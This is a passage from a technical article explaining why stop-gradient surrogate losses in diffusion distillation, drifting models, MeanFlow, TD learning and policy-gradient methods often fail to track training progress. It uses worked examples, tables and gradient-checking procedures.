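If the generator's spread stays constant during a run, the loss is the KL divergence times a fixed factor, $1/s^2$, so a falling loss means progress. This no longer holds if the spread changes. For example, when the target has variance 1, a generator with variance 1 and a mean of 2 has a loss and a KL divergence of 2. A generator with the right mean but a variance of 0.1 has a higher loss, 4.05, but a lower KL divergence, 0.70.

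The expected loss is half the squared distance between the scores of two distributions, averaged over the generator's images. Score matching minimises the same kind of distance, so the loss value measures a mismatch between the distributions, but not the KL divergence whose gradient trains the generator.

### When the tracking network is out of date

In practice the software can only compare the teacher with the tracking network. If the tracking network still estimates a mean of 0 when the generator's mean is $m$, its score equals the teacher's. The printed loss is then 0, even though the KL divergence is 0.5.

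Without guidance (described below), a DMD run starts with a distribution-matching loss of exactly 0, before the generator has learned anything. The published algorithm initialises the tracking network as a copy of the teacher and updates the generator first, so both networks make identical estimates at that first update. The loss can rise only once the tracking network begins to learn how the generated images differ from real ones.

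In *Distribution Backtracking Builds a Faster Convergence Trajectory for Diffusion Distillation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out that the teacher's score is also unreliable early in training, because the generated images then lie far outside the teacher's training data. They first train a copy of the teacher to imitate the untrained generator, usually for about 200 iterations, and save checkpoints along the way. The generator then learns from these checkpoints in reverse order, ending with the original teacher. The loss compares the generator with a temporary target, so it can be close to 0 just before a switch to the next checkpoint, when the generator may still be far from the final target.

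DMD2, a successor from 2024, updates the generator and the tracking network at different rates so that the tracking network can keep up with the generator. It also adds the loss of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which another network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones.

### How DMD's rescaling changes the value

DMD divides the difference between the two estimates by the average absolute difference between the generated image and the teacher's estimate. This keeps the size of the gradient similar across noise levels. In the Gaussian example, suppose that every pixel is an independent copy of the one-dimensional case. With noise level $\sigma$, the rescaled movement is

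$$g = \frac{m}{\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,m + \tfrac{s}{\sigma}\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}\; z\,\big|},$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable. The denominator is never smaller than $|m|$, so the loss can't exceed 0.5.

At noise level 1, the loss for $m = s = 0.1$ drops from 50 to 0.37, and for $m = s = 10$ it rises from 0.005 to 0.008. Their ratio shrinks from 10,000 to about 48. The ratio stays above 1 because the noise is ten times the spread in the first case and a tenth of the spread in the second. The table shows the rescaled loss for $s = 1$.

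| Mean $m$ | KL divergence | Loss at noise 0.1 | Loss at noise 1 | Loss at noise 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.366 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.030 | 0.453 | 0.491 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.255 | 0.366 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

At any fixed noise level, the loss falls as the generator improves, but at noise level 10, reducing the KL divergence from 50 to 2 lowers the loss by less than 2 percent. Each step also uses a random noise level, which alone moves the loss between 0.008 and 0.366 for $m = 1$. A loss of 0.366 can come from a generator with a KL divergence of 50 or of 0.5.

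The rescaling does improve the generator. On CIFAR-10, it gave an FID of 2.66, compared with 3.60 for DreamFusion's weighting.

### Other terms in the same log

DMD adds a regression loss, which compares the generator's image with the one the teacher produces from the same noise in many steps. This loss is easier to interpret because a lower value means a closer copy. But a model trained on it alone had an FID of 9.21 on ImageNet at 64 pixels, against 2.62 for the full method. Without the regression loss, FID was 5.61 and the images became less varied, with one grey car appearing repeatedly. The distribution-matching loss can fail to penalize this collapse because a score doesn't change when its density is multiplied by a constant. Within one group of images, the score is therefore the same whether the generator produces that group too often or too rarely.

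Text-to-image models also use guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the teacher's estimates with and without the text prompt. *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps DMD's stop-gradient loss and rescaling but gives guidance a separate loss. The movement from this loss depends only on the teacher's two estimates, so it doesn't disappear when the generator matches the teacher's distribution. Suppose the movements from the two losses are 0.3 and −0.3 for every pixel. The movements cancel, so the generator stays where it is. But each loss depends on the square of its movement, so both are 0.045 and the total is 0.09.

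### Drifting models and the case for the value

Drifting models, which Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, introduced in February, need neither a teacher nor a tracking network. They compute the movement directly from a batch of real images $y_j$ and generated images $x_k$. In its simplest form, the movement of a generated image $x$, called the drift, is

$$V(x) = \sum_j w_j\,(y_j - x) - \sum_k w'_k\,(x_k - x).$$

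The first sum pulls $x$ towards real images and the second pushes it away from other generated ones. The weights in each sum add up to 1, and closer images get larger weights. The loss is $\lVert x - \mathrm{sg}(x + V(x)) \rVert^2$, which has the same form as the loss at the start of the section without the factor of one half, and its value is the squared drift $\lVert V(x) \rVert^2$.

Deng and colleagues make a reasonable case for using this value to judge progress. If the generated and real distributions are the same, the two sums cancel on average and the drift is zero. In their two-dimensional experiments, the loss fell as the generated points approached the target, and they report that samples were better when the squared drift was smaller. They also prove that for a Gaussian weighting function, a drift of zero everywhere implies that the distributions match. For the weighting function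 they use in practice, they prove this only when both distributions are Gaussian.

The loss value is meaningful only if attraction and repulsion balance. When Deng and colleagues multiplied the attraction by 1.5, FID on ImageNet rose from 8.46 to 41.05, and with attraction alone it was 177.14. Without repulsion, the drift is zero wherever a generated image equals the weighted average of the real images around it, so a generator could have a loss of 0 while producing only one image.

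### A tiny drift without a match

Even with balanced forces, the drift can be almost zero when the distributions differ. In *On the Wasserstein Gradient Flow Interpretation of Drifting Models*, Gretton, Wenliang and colleagues (2026) study a target and a generator that both produce only the values −1 and +1, but in different proportions. Suppose the target produces each value half the time, while the generator produces −1 10 percent of the time and +1 otherwise. If a point's weight falls with distance as $\exp(-\text{distance}^2/0.5)$, a point at the other value has $e^{-8} \approx 0.0003$ times the weight of a point at the same value.

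At +1, where there are too many generated points, the drift is −0.0006. The squared drift averages 0.000003 over all generated points, even though 40 percent of the probability is in the wrong place and the KL divergence is 0.37. A drift based on optimal transport, which moves probability to where it is missing while moving it as little as possible, would be −0.89 at +1. The theorem for Gaussian weights still holds because the drift is not exactly zero, but 0.000003 would be indistinguishable from zero in a training log. Gretton and colleagues prove that an algorithm closely related to the practical drifting algorithm has the same weakness.

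They also describe other ways in which the drift could shrink without a match. The generated points might collapse so that attraction and repulsion cancel, or spread out so far that all weights become nearly equal. Because of the stop-gradient, training doesn't search for such states directly. If the drift is exact and comes from a true objective, they show, the surrogate has that objective's gradient up to a constant factor. (Whether the practical drift comes from any objective is a separate question.)

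A batch estimate of the drift also contains sampling noise. The average squared estimate is the square of its mean plus its variance, so even a perfect generator has a positive loss that depends on the batch size. Larger batches also help training. With 64 generated images per class, Deng and colleagues lowered the FID from 20.43 to 8.46 by using 64 real images per class instead of one.

The ImageNet experiments compute the drift on features from an image-recognition network and divide each feature's drift by its root mean square over the batch. With one setting of how quickly the weights fall with distance, the loss is therefore 1 for every feature, however good the generator is. The default recipe rescales the drifts for three settings separately and adds them. The loss per feature is then about 3 if the three drifts are unrelated and 9 if they are identical, so it mainly reflects how closely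 they agree. The squared drift may be a useful measure of progress in the two-dimensional experiments, but the rescaling in the recipe that produces the best images removes most of that information from the logged loss.

### MeanFlow and a target that depends on the network

MeanFlow, from May 2025, applies a similar technique to a velocity instead of an image. It starts from flow matching, which connects an image $x$ and noise $e$ by a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)x + te$, with velocity $e - x$. Many lines pass through the same point, so a flow-matching network learns their average velocity $v$ at that point. It generates an image by following $v$ in small steps.

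A MeanFlow network learns $u$, the mean of $v$ over a whole interval from $r$ to $t$. One step from $t = 1$ to $r = 0$ then produces the image $z_1 - u$. By definition, $(t-r)\,u$ is the integral of $v$ from $r$ to $t$. Differentiating with respect to $t$ gives

$$u = v - (t-r)\,\frac{du}{dt}.$$

The true $v$ and $du/dt$ are unknown during training, so the right-hand side can't serve as the target directly. Training instead substitutes $e - x$ for $v$ and the network's own derivative for $du/dt$, applies a stop-gradient, and uses the result as the target for $u$. This target changes whenever the network does, so the loss doesn't measure how close the network is to a fixed goal.

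In December 2025 Geng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Mean Flows*, rearranged the equation so that the network-dependent part is on the prediction side:

$$L = \Big\lVert\, u_\theta + (t-r)\,\mathrm{sg}\Big(\frac{du_\theta}{dt}\Big) - (e - x) \Big\rVert^2.$$

The target is now $e - x$, which doesn't depend on the network. The rearrangement alone doesn't change the loss's value or gradient, because the difference inside the square is the same. But it reveals a flaw in the original method, which used the random velocity $e - x$ as the direction in which $z$ moves when computing $du_\theta/dt$. The prediction therefore depended on a quantity that can't be determined from $z$. Geng and colleagues instead used the network's own estimate of $v$ as the direction.

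To see how much this matters, suppose the data and the noise are both normal with variance 1, with $r = 0$ and $t = 0.75$.

| Network | Original loss | Improved loss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs 0 everywhere | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Perfect | 2.56 | 1.60 |

The original loss is higher for the perfect network than for one that has learned nothing. The 1.60 that remains in the improved loss is the variance of $e - x$ around its average, and no network can predict this random variation. The derivative in the original loss multiplies that variance by the square of the factor by which a small change in $z_t$ changes the final image. That square is 1.6 here, and it could be much larger for real images.

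Geng and colleagues saw the same pattern in training. They plotted the losses only for samples with $t \neq r$, since the derivative term vanishes when $t = r$. The original loss was very noisy and did not fall, even though training with it produced a working one-step generator. The improved loss was far less noisy and fell steadily. They note that including the samples with $t = r$ can make the original method's overall loss fall. That fall could come entirely from ordinary flow matching, so it would not be evidence that one-step generation had improved.

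On ImageNet at 256 pixels, the original method had an FID of 3.43 and the improved one 1.72. Geng and colleagues also changed the architecture and how the model handles guidance, so the new loss accounts for only part of the gain.

### What researchers monitor instead

All of these projects judge their models by measurements on finished images, most often by FID. The statistics it compares are the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features from a fixed network, Inception. With subscripts for real and generated images,

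$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

FID uses the same network and real images for every training method, so its scale is the same for all of them. It is also faster to compute for one-step generators. At 90 milliseconds per image, DMD can generate the 30,000 images for one evaluation in 45 minutes on a single processor, while Stable Diffusion would need about 22 hours.

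Yin and colleagues published a log of one long DMD run that tracks progress by FID. FID fell from 23.88 after 5,400 iterations to 16.10 after 21,100, then stayed between 16.7 and 17.0 for the next four entries. It fell to 15.61 after they lowered the maximum noise level, and ended at 14.93 after 165,000 iterations. During the run, they raised the weight of the regression loss from 0.1 to 1 and later reduced it to 0.25. A regression loss of 0.4 would have added 0.04 to the total loss at a weight of 0.1 and 0.4 at a weight of 1, so the total would have been useless for comparing these stages.

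FID compares only the means and covariances of the two sets of features, so it misses any other difference between them. It also tends to worsen with strong guidance, which people often use to make images look better. For Stable Diffusion, raising the guidance scale from 3 to 8 worsened FID from 8.78 to 13.45, yet Yin and colleagues trained a second generator at 8 for its visual quality. The best guidance scale also changes during training. Geng and colleagues found that stronger models generally need less guidance, so comparing two checkpoints at one fixed scale can favour the weaker one.

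The choice of image-recognition network also matters. Inception learned from ImageNet labels, so a generator may get a better FID if it was trained on features from a network that also learned those labels. When Deng and colleagues trained their feature network without labels, FID rose from 1.54 to 1.72. They also computed the same distance with features from DINO, a network trained without labels. FID was best at a guidance scale of 1, but the DINO distance improved from 143.4 at that scale to 96.5 at a scale of 2.

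They added two checks for problems that FID can miss. To look for missing kinds of images, they measured recall, the share of real images that resemble something the generator produces. Recall was 0.62, compared with 0.57 for a well-known multi-step diffusion model. To look for memorisation, they compared each generated image with its nearest training image. The average similarity was 0.850, lower than the 0.890 for real images outside the training set, so the generator doesn't seem to be copying its training images.

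## When no loss function lies behind the update

The loss logged for GRPO is zero, but its updates follow the gradient of a known function, so an engineer who wants a more informative value can log that function instead. Some training methods have no such function to log, because their updates are not the gradient of any function.

### Semi-gradients and the symmetry test

Researchers call the update from a loss with a stop-gradient a semi-gradient, because the software differentiates only some occurrences of the model. Shen, Goldstein and colleagues define it in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* by writing the loss as a function $O(a, b)$, where $a$ stands for the occurrences that the software differentiates and $b$ for the frozen ones. The printed loss is $O(\theta, \theta)$, and the update uses the derivative with respect to $a$ only. For $x \cdot \mathrm{sg}(x)$, this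 function is $O(a, b) = ab$.

A training method assigns an update direction $V$ to every setting of the parameters. This field of directions is conservative if it is the gradient of some single function $F$. In that case each component $V_i$ is the derivative of $F$ with respect to $\theta_i$. Since the order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function,

$$\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial \theta_j} = \frac{\partial V_j}{\partial \theta_i}$$

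for every pair of parameters. These derivatives form a matrix, the Jacobian, and the condition means that the matrix is symmetric. If a smooth field has a symmetric Jacobian everywhere, the function $F$ exists. A single point with an asymmetric Jacobian rules it out.

An update can lack an objective only when there are two or more parameters, because with one parameter there is no pair of cross-derivatives to compare. For example, the gradient of $x \cdot \mathrm{sg}(x)$, where $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient operator, is $x$. This is the derivative of $x^2/2$, so an objective exists, although the printed value is $x^2$.

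### An update that goes in circles

Suppose the model is a point $p = (x, y)$ and the training method moves it in the direction $v = (-y, x)$, at right angles to its position. The surrogate loss has the same form as in one-step image generation:

$$L = \tfrac12 \lVert p - \mathrm{sg}(p + v) \rVert^2.$$

Its value is $\tfrac12(x^2 + y^2)$. The first component of $v$ changes with $y$ at a rate of −1, and the second changes with $x$ at a rate of +1, so the field is not conservative.

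With infinitely small steps, a point that starts at $(1, 0)$ circles the origin forever, and the loss stays at 0.5. With steps of 0.1, each update multiplies $x^2 + y^2$ by 1.01. After 100 steps, the point has circled the origin about one and a half times and the loss has grown from 0.5 to 1.35. The update is zero only at the origin, and the point never gets closer to it.

No other number computed from the point's position could measure progress either. After a full circle the point is back where it started, so any such number has returned to its starting value and can't have kept falling along the way.

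An update with an asymmetric Jacobian can converge instead of circling. If the frozen target is the point $(-y, x)$ itself, the movement is $(-x-y,\ x-y)$. This field is not conservative either, but the point now spirals into the origin. The printed loss is $x^2 + y^2$, and with steps of 0.1 it falls by 18 percent per step. So the loss can be a good measure of progress even without an objective, but both convergence and the loss's reliability have to be checked for the particular method.

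### Fixed points and the noise floor

Shen and colleagues found a large class of losses for which the second check is simple. The model $f$ appears once outside the stop-gradient, and the frozen target depends linearly on a random label $w$, apart from a term without $w$:

$$L[f] = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert f(z) - \mathrm{sg}\big(P[f](z) + (Q[f](z) + R(z))\, w\big) \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $z$ is the input, $P$ and $Q$ may depend on the model, and $R$ must not. In MeanFlow, which trains a network to cross an interval in one step, the label is the velocity from an image to its noise, and $Q$ contains the network's derivative.

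Their theorem states that the update is zero exactly when the model equals its own target, with the label replaced by its average for that input. Such a model is a fixed point of the target. They also prove that the loss splits into two parts:

$$L[f] = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(z) \rVert^2 + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert (Q[f](z) + R(z))\,(w - \mathbb{E}[w \mid z]) \big\rVert^2.$$

The residual $g$ is the model minus its averaged target, so the first part of the loss is zero only at a fixed point. The second part is a noise floor from the label's random variation. If $Q$ doesn't depend on the model, the floor is the same for every model, and a lower loss means a smaller residual. Otherwise, the loss may be lower only because the floor is lower.

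The MeanFlow example with normally distributed data and noise shows the difference. The table splits the losses given earlier, which have no factor of ½.

| Loss | Network | Squared residual | Noise floor | Printed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Outputs 0 everywhere | 0.40 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| Original | Perfect | 0 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Improved | Outputs 0 everywhere | 0.40 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| Improved | Perfect | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

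With the original loss, learning removes the residual of 0.40 but raises the floor by 0.96. In Improved Mean Flows, Geng and colleagues removed the random velocity from the term with the network's derivative, so $Q$ is zero and the floor stays at 1.60. They made this change to lower variance and make training more stable, according to *Multimarginal flow matching with optimal transport potentials* (2026). The change also makes the printed value usable.

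The original loss also shows why the stop-gradient is necessary. Without it, training would minimise the printed value, which the table shows is lower for a network that has learned nothing than for a perfect one. Shen and colleagues prove that the update is then no longer zero at the correct solution.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, has the same kind of moving floor. It trains a network $V$ to predict the total future reward from a state $s$. The target is the next reward $r$ plus the network's own prediction for the next state $s'$:

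$$L = \big(V(s) - \mathrm{sg}(r + \gamma V(s'))\big)^2.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less.

Suppose a game starts with a coin flip that leads to either a winning position, which earns 1, or a losing one, which earns 0. With $\gamma = 1$, the correct predictions are 0.5 for the start, 1 for the winning position and 0 for the losing one. Their squared temporal-difference errors add up to 0.25 per game. A network that wrongly predicts 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 has a total of only 0.125, because moving the two later predictions closer together reduces the squared error at the coin flip from 0.25 to 0.0625 and adds only 0.0625 at the end of the game.

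### Convergence without an objective

Shen and colleagues applied the symmetry test to MeanFlow and Improved Mean Flows, and both methods failed. Neither follows the gradient of any function, so the usual proofs that gradient descent converges don't apply. For Improved Mean Flows, the printed loss still equals the squared residual plus a constant, so its value has a clear meaning even though the updates don't follow its gradient.

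Convergence can instead be proved directly. For MeanFlow, the network at training time $\tau$ can be described exactly. It carries a point along the correct path for the first part of the interval, then applies the untrained network's map to the rest. The untrained part is a fraction $e^{-\tau}$ of the interval, which is 37 percent at $\tau = 1$ and 5 percent at $\tau = 3$. In the example above, a network that starts by outputting 0 would therefore converge to the correct map while its original loss rose from 2.00 to 2.56.

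The proof assumes a network that can represent any function, infinitely small steps and exact averages over the data. For Improved Mean Flows, it also assumes that the network has already learned the exact velocity at every point. Real training satisfies none of these conditions exactly.

Meeting the theorem's conditions doesn't guarantee better images either. Shen and colleagues moved the stop-gradients in two related losses so that the theorem applied. The change also reduced memory use by more than a third. On CIFAR-10, the one-step FID improved from 122.0 to 25.4 for one loss and worsened from 25.3 to 47.6 for the other.

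### Drifting fields

Drifting models move each generated image towards nearby real images and away from other generated ones. Deng and colleagues saw it as an advantage of the stop-gradient loss that it can use any field of movements. In *Drifting Fields are not Conservative*, Franz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) asked whether this freedom is necessary. They tested the field in the space of images, with the generator's distribution held fixed, and found that it is generally not conservative, meaning that it is not the gradient of any scalar function.

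The cause is the division that makes the weights of nearby images add up to 1. It multiplies the movement by a factor that varies from place to place, which can destroy the symmetry of derivatives that a gradient must have. For example, the field $(1, 0)$ is the gradient of $x$. Multiplying it by $y$ gives $(y, 0)$, which is not the gradient of any function because its first component changes with $y$ while its second doesn't change with $x$.

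For any weight $k$ that depends only on distance, the pull before the division, $\sum_j k(x, y_j)(y_j - x)$, is a gradient. If the weight is Gaussian, $\exp(-r^2/2\sigma^2)$ at distance $r$, this pull is $\sigma^2$ times the gradient of the total weight. Dividing by the total weight then gives $\sigma^2$ times the gradient of its logarithm, so the field stays conservative. Deng and colleagues use the weight $\exp(-r/\sigma)$ instead. The pull is then the gradient of a different total, the sum of

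$$k^{\#} = \sigma\,(r + \sigma)\, e^{-r/\sigma}.$$

Franz and colleagues divide by the sum of $k^{\#}$, which makes the field conservative again. They prove that among weights that depend only on distance, the Gaussian is the only one for which the two divisions give the same field up to a constant.

The new field has an ordinary loss, the average of $\ln(q^{\#}/p^{\#})$ over the generated images. Here $q^{\#}$ and $p^{\#}$ are smoothed estimates of the densities of generated and real images. The table gives the best FID for each method, averaged over three runs for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing).

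| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, weight $e^{-r/\sigma}$ | 45.02 | 75.69 | 8.67 |
| Original formula, weight $e^{-r/\sigma}$ | 10.95 | 48.65 | – |
| New loss, weight $e^{-r/\sigma}$ | 29.12 | 54.57 | 9.35 |
| New loss, Gaussian weight | 7.21 | 30.57 | 9.43 |

The first two rows differ because the original code multiplies the drift by a position-dependent factor that isn't in the published formula. Once Franz and colleagues had corrected this, the non-conservative field did better than the new loss with the same weight on both small datasets, though the MNIST results for the new loss varied widely between runs. The large gains over the original code therefore don't show that a conservative field is better. On ImageNet the new loss was slightly worse, with one run per setting. The results do support the weaker claim that a method can drop the non-conservative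 part and still produce images of similar quality.

The printed value can be unreliable even when an ordinary loss lies behind the update. The software holds $q^{\#}$ constant when it differentiates, but $q^{\#}$ changes as the generator learns. Suppose the real data are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the generator has the same mean, and smoothing adds 1 to both variances.

| Generator variance | New loss | KL divergence between the smoothed distributions |
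|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.036 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.142 | 0.292 |

A generator with variance 2 has a lower loss than the perfect generator, so the loss rises late in training. The KL divergence avoids this problem by averaging the same log-ratio over smoothed samples. If the weight is Gaussian, an engineer can get these samples by adding the corresponding noise to the generated images.

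### Why a small Bellman error need not mean accurate values

In TD learning, the residual is called the Bellman error, and it is the difference between the prediction for a state and the average target for that state. The value error is the difference between the prediction and the true expected reward, which engineers care about but usually can't measure. If the Bellman error is zero in every state, the value error is zero too. But *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) showed that when the Bellman error is small but not zero everywhere, it is a surprisingly poor measure of the value error.

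The two errors are related by

$$\text{Bellman error}(s) = \text{value error}(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{value error}(s')\big],$$

so errors in the same direction largely cancel. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and every prediction is too high by 1, the Bellman error is 0.01. If the predictions are instead too high or too low by 1 at random, the Bellman error averages 1 in absolute size. Conversely, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

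Missing data make this worse. Suppose all rewards are 0 and the data contain only the step from a first state to a second. A network that predicts 99 for the first state and 100 for the second has a Bellman error of $99 - 0.99 \cdot 100 = 0$, although both predictions should be 0.

Fujimoto and colleagues compared two ways of learning values for simulated robots. Bellman residual minimisation differentiates both predictions in the loss. Fitted Q-evaluation is a semi-gradient method that takes its target from a frozen copy of the network and updates the copy periodically. The training data came either from the policy under evaluation or from a noisy version that chose a random action half the time. The table gives the mean squared Bellman error and the value error as a share of the average true value.

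| Robot and data | Bellman error, residual minimisation | Value error | Bellman error, fitted Q-evaluation | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, same policy | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noisy policy | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, same policy | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noisy policy | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisy Humanoid data, the semi-gradient method had almost 7,000 times the Bellman error but less than a sixth of the value error. A noise floor can't explain this, because the simulations and the policy under evaluation were deterministic. The loss that fitted Q-evaluation itself minimises predicted value error no better.

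The Bellman error is more useful in narrower comparisons. Fujimoto and colleagues found a strong correlation between Bellman error and value error for value functions trained by one method and tested on the policy's own data. Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues identified conditions under which Bellman errors can help choose among policies in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (2023). Using a more accurate estimator of the Bellman error, they selected policies well on several tasks, including Atari games.

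### A policy gradient that is not a gradient

In policy gradient methods, the gradient of the discounted reward multiplies the contribution of step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Most implementations leave out this factor but still discount the later rewards they credit to each action. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function.

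Their example has two states. In the first, the policy continues to the second state with probability $p_1$ and otherwise stops. In the second, it earns a reward of 1 with probability $p_2$ and otherwise 0. Each probability depends on its own parameter, $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$, through the S-shaped logistic function. The update is

$$V_1 = \gamma\, p_1(1-p_1)\, p_2, \qquad V_2 = p_1\, p_2(1-p_2).$$

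If both probabilities are 0.5 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the derivative of $V_1$ with respect to $\theta_2$ is 0.05625 and that of $V_2$ with respect to $\theta_1$ is 0.0625. The two derivatives are equal only if $\gamma = 1$, when the update is the gradient of the expected reward, $p_1 p_2$.

In another example, the policy uses the same probability $p$ of choosing the first action in every state. Always choosing this action earns +1, −2 and +100, a total of 99, while always choosing the other earns −1, +2 and −100. With $\gamma = 0$, the update credits each decision only with its immediate reward. The first decision pushes $p$ up, but the second pushes it down twice as hard, so training drives $p$ to 0. That gives the worst total reward, −99, and the worst discounted reward, −1. With the missing factor, only the first decision would count and $p$ would rise.

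The update goes wrong because it ignores how changing the policy changes the states the policy reaches. The per-token shortcut in distillation has a similar flaw, and Zucchet and Linderman note that this shortcut biases the gradient.

All eight popular algorithms that Nota and Thomas reviewed leave out the factor, and only one of the papers mentions doing so. Why these methods often work well anyway is still an open question. The proof doesn't cover PPO's loss on a fixed batch, which has an ordinary gradient. GRPO as described earlier doesn't discount rewards, so this problem doesn't affect it. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the common update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted reward. An engineer who accepts this view can log the undiscounted reward, though individual updates may lower it.

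### What convergence theory offers instead of a curve

An engineer can use a convergence proof to predict before a run where training should end up and sometimes how fast. If TD learning replaces every prediction with its exact average target, each round multiplies the largest value error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 69 rounds are enough to halve that error, regardless of how the printed loss changes.

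This guarantee requires updates to every state. Nota and Thomas point to a weaker guarantee for predictions that are weighted sums of fixed features and are trained on data from the policy under evaluation. In that case, TD learning converges, and its value error is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest error the features allow. With neural networks, the predictions can grow without limit.

The theory also suggests measuring the residual at the fixed point. If a simulator can return to the same state, an engineer can draw two independent next states from it and multiply the two errors instead of squaring one. The noise then averages to zero, leaving only the squared residual. In the coin-flip game, this gives 0 for the correct predictions and 0.0625 for the wrong ones, which reverses the misleading order of the printed losses. But as the Bellman error shows, a small residual doesn't guarantee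 accurate predictions.

*Finite-Particle Convergence Rates for Conservative and Non-Conservative Drifting Models* (Balasubramanian, 2026) bounds the average remaining drift over a run. It gives such bounds for both conservative and non-conservative fields under suitable conditions, so a guarantee doesn't require a conservative field. A conservative field doesn't ensure steady progress either, because the function it descends changes with the generated points. Under favourable assumptions, the bound for the conservative field shrinks as $N^{-1/(d+4)}$ with $N$ generated points in $d$ dimensions. Halving it takes 64 times as many points in two dimensions and 16,384 times as many in ten. The guarantee covers only the drift, which can be almost zero even when the generated and target distributions don't match, as in the earlier example of a generator with two possible outputs.

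## Testing the gradient before a run

If the printed loss doesn't measure progress, it usually doesn't reveal a wrong gradient either. For example, a GRPO loss still prints as 0 when the sign of every advantage is reversed, even though training then makes wrong answers more likely. Engineers can find such mistakes before a run by testing the loss function on a problem so small that a program can compute the correct gradient exactly.

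### Listing every outcome

The test keeps the real loss function but replaces the language model with a small table of logits. With a vocabulary of three tokens and answers of three tokens, only 27 answers are possible, and a table with a separate row for each preceding text has 39 parameters. The programmer assigns a reward to each answer and then takes these steps:

1. Compute the probability of each answer from the table. The sum of probability times reward is the exact expected reward.
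2. Raise one parameter by a small amount $h$, then lower it by $h$, and recompute the expected reward each time. The difference between the two results, divided by $2h$, is the slope for that parameter. Do this for all 39.
3. Pass each answer to the loss function and let the software compute the gradient.
4. Average these gradients, weighting each by the probability of its answer. The weights must be plain numbers, so that the software doesn't differentiate them.
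5. Reverse the sign, because training minimises the loss, and compare the result with the slopes from step 2.

For a policy that chooses the first of two actions with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, with rewards of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, the exact slope of the expected reward at $\theta = 0$ is 0.25. Finite differences with $h = 0.001$ give 0.24999998. The log-derivative estimator gives 0.5 for the first action and 0 for the second, which average to 0.25 because the two actions are equally likely.

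With more parameters, cosine similarity compares the directions of the two gradients, and the ratio of their lengths compares their scales. The test involves no random sampling, so in double precision both numbers should be 1 to several decimal places. A cosine of 0.997 therefore means that the gradients really differ, even though it would be excellent for a sampled gradient.

The gradient should be tested at more than one setting of the parameters. At the first update on a batch, every importance ratio is 1, so a mistake in the ratio may not show. A second test should weight the answers by the probabilities of a slightly older policy, with the ratios still inside the clipping range. A third should use extreme probabilities. *Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) describes implementations that limit a token's log-ratio to a fixed range before computing the KL penalty, to prevent overflow. Outside that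 range the penalty is large but its slope is zero, so it no longer pulls the token back towards the reference model. Jung often saw a few such tokens drift away before a run collapsed, and replaced the limit with a straight-line extension of the penalty.

### Why finite differences of the printed loss test the wrong thing

Programmers usually check a derivative by applying finite differences to the function they differentiated. For a surrogate loss, this check can fail even when the code is correct. The GRPO loss with one update per batch is 0 at all parameter values, so its finite differences are 0 although the correct update isn't. The two-action surrogate has an expected value of $-p \ln p$ on fresh samples. At $p = 0.1$, the slope of that value is +1.30 and the slope of minus the expected reward is −1, so the two slopes have opposite signs.

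Holding the samples and all stop-gradient values fixed removes the disagreement, but the check then confirms only that the software differentiates the expression correctly. A loss with the reward's sign reversed would still pass. To catch such an error, the finite differences have to come from the true objective, computed by separate code that doesn't call the loss function.

### An error of scale

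Some mismatches are harmless. Many losses subtract the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and that mean includes the answer's own reward. Jung proves that, for groups of $G$ answers, this multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - 1/G$. The other answers are independent of this one, so subtracting their rewards doesn't change the expected gradient, but subtracting $1/G$ of the answer's own reward removes $1/G$ of it. The factor is 0.875 for groups of eight and 0.5 for groups of two.

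The direction stays correct, so the error acts like a learning rate that is 12.5 percent lower. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust each step to the recent size of the gradient, largely cancel it. The error matters a little more in a loss with a separate KL term, because that term doesn't shrink, so a KL weight of 0.04 acts like one of 0.046. RLOO avoids the error by leaving the answer's own reward out of the mean.

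Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, has a different effect. Suppose a policy has a separate logit for each of two problems and solves one half the time and the other 10 percent of the time. The objective is the sum of the two success rates. If each answer is marked right or wrong, a group of eight answers has 256 possible outcomes per problem, few enough to list.

| Update | Problem solved 50% of the time | Problem solved 10% of the time |
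|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| Group mean subtracted | 0.219 | 0.079 |
| Also divided by standard deviation | 0.464 | 0.209 |

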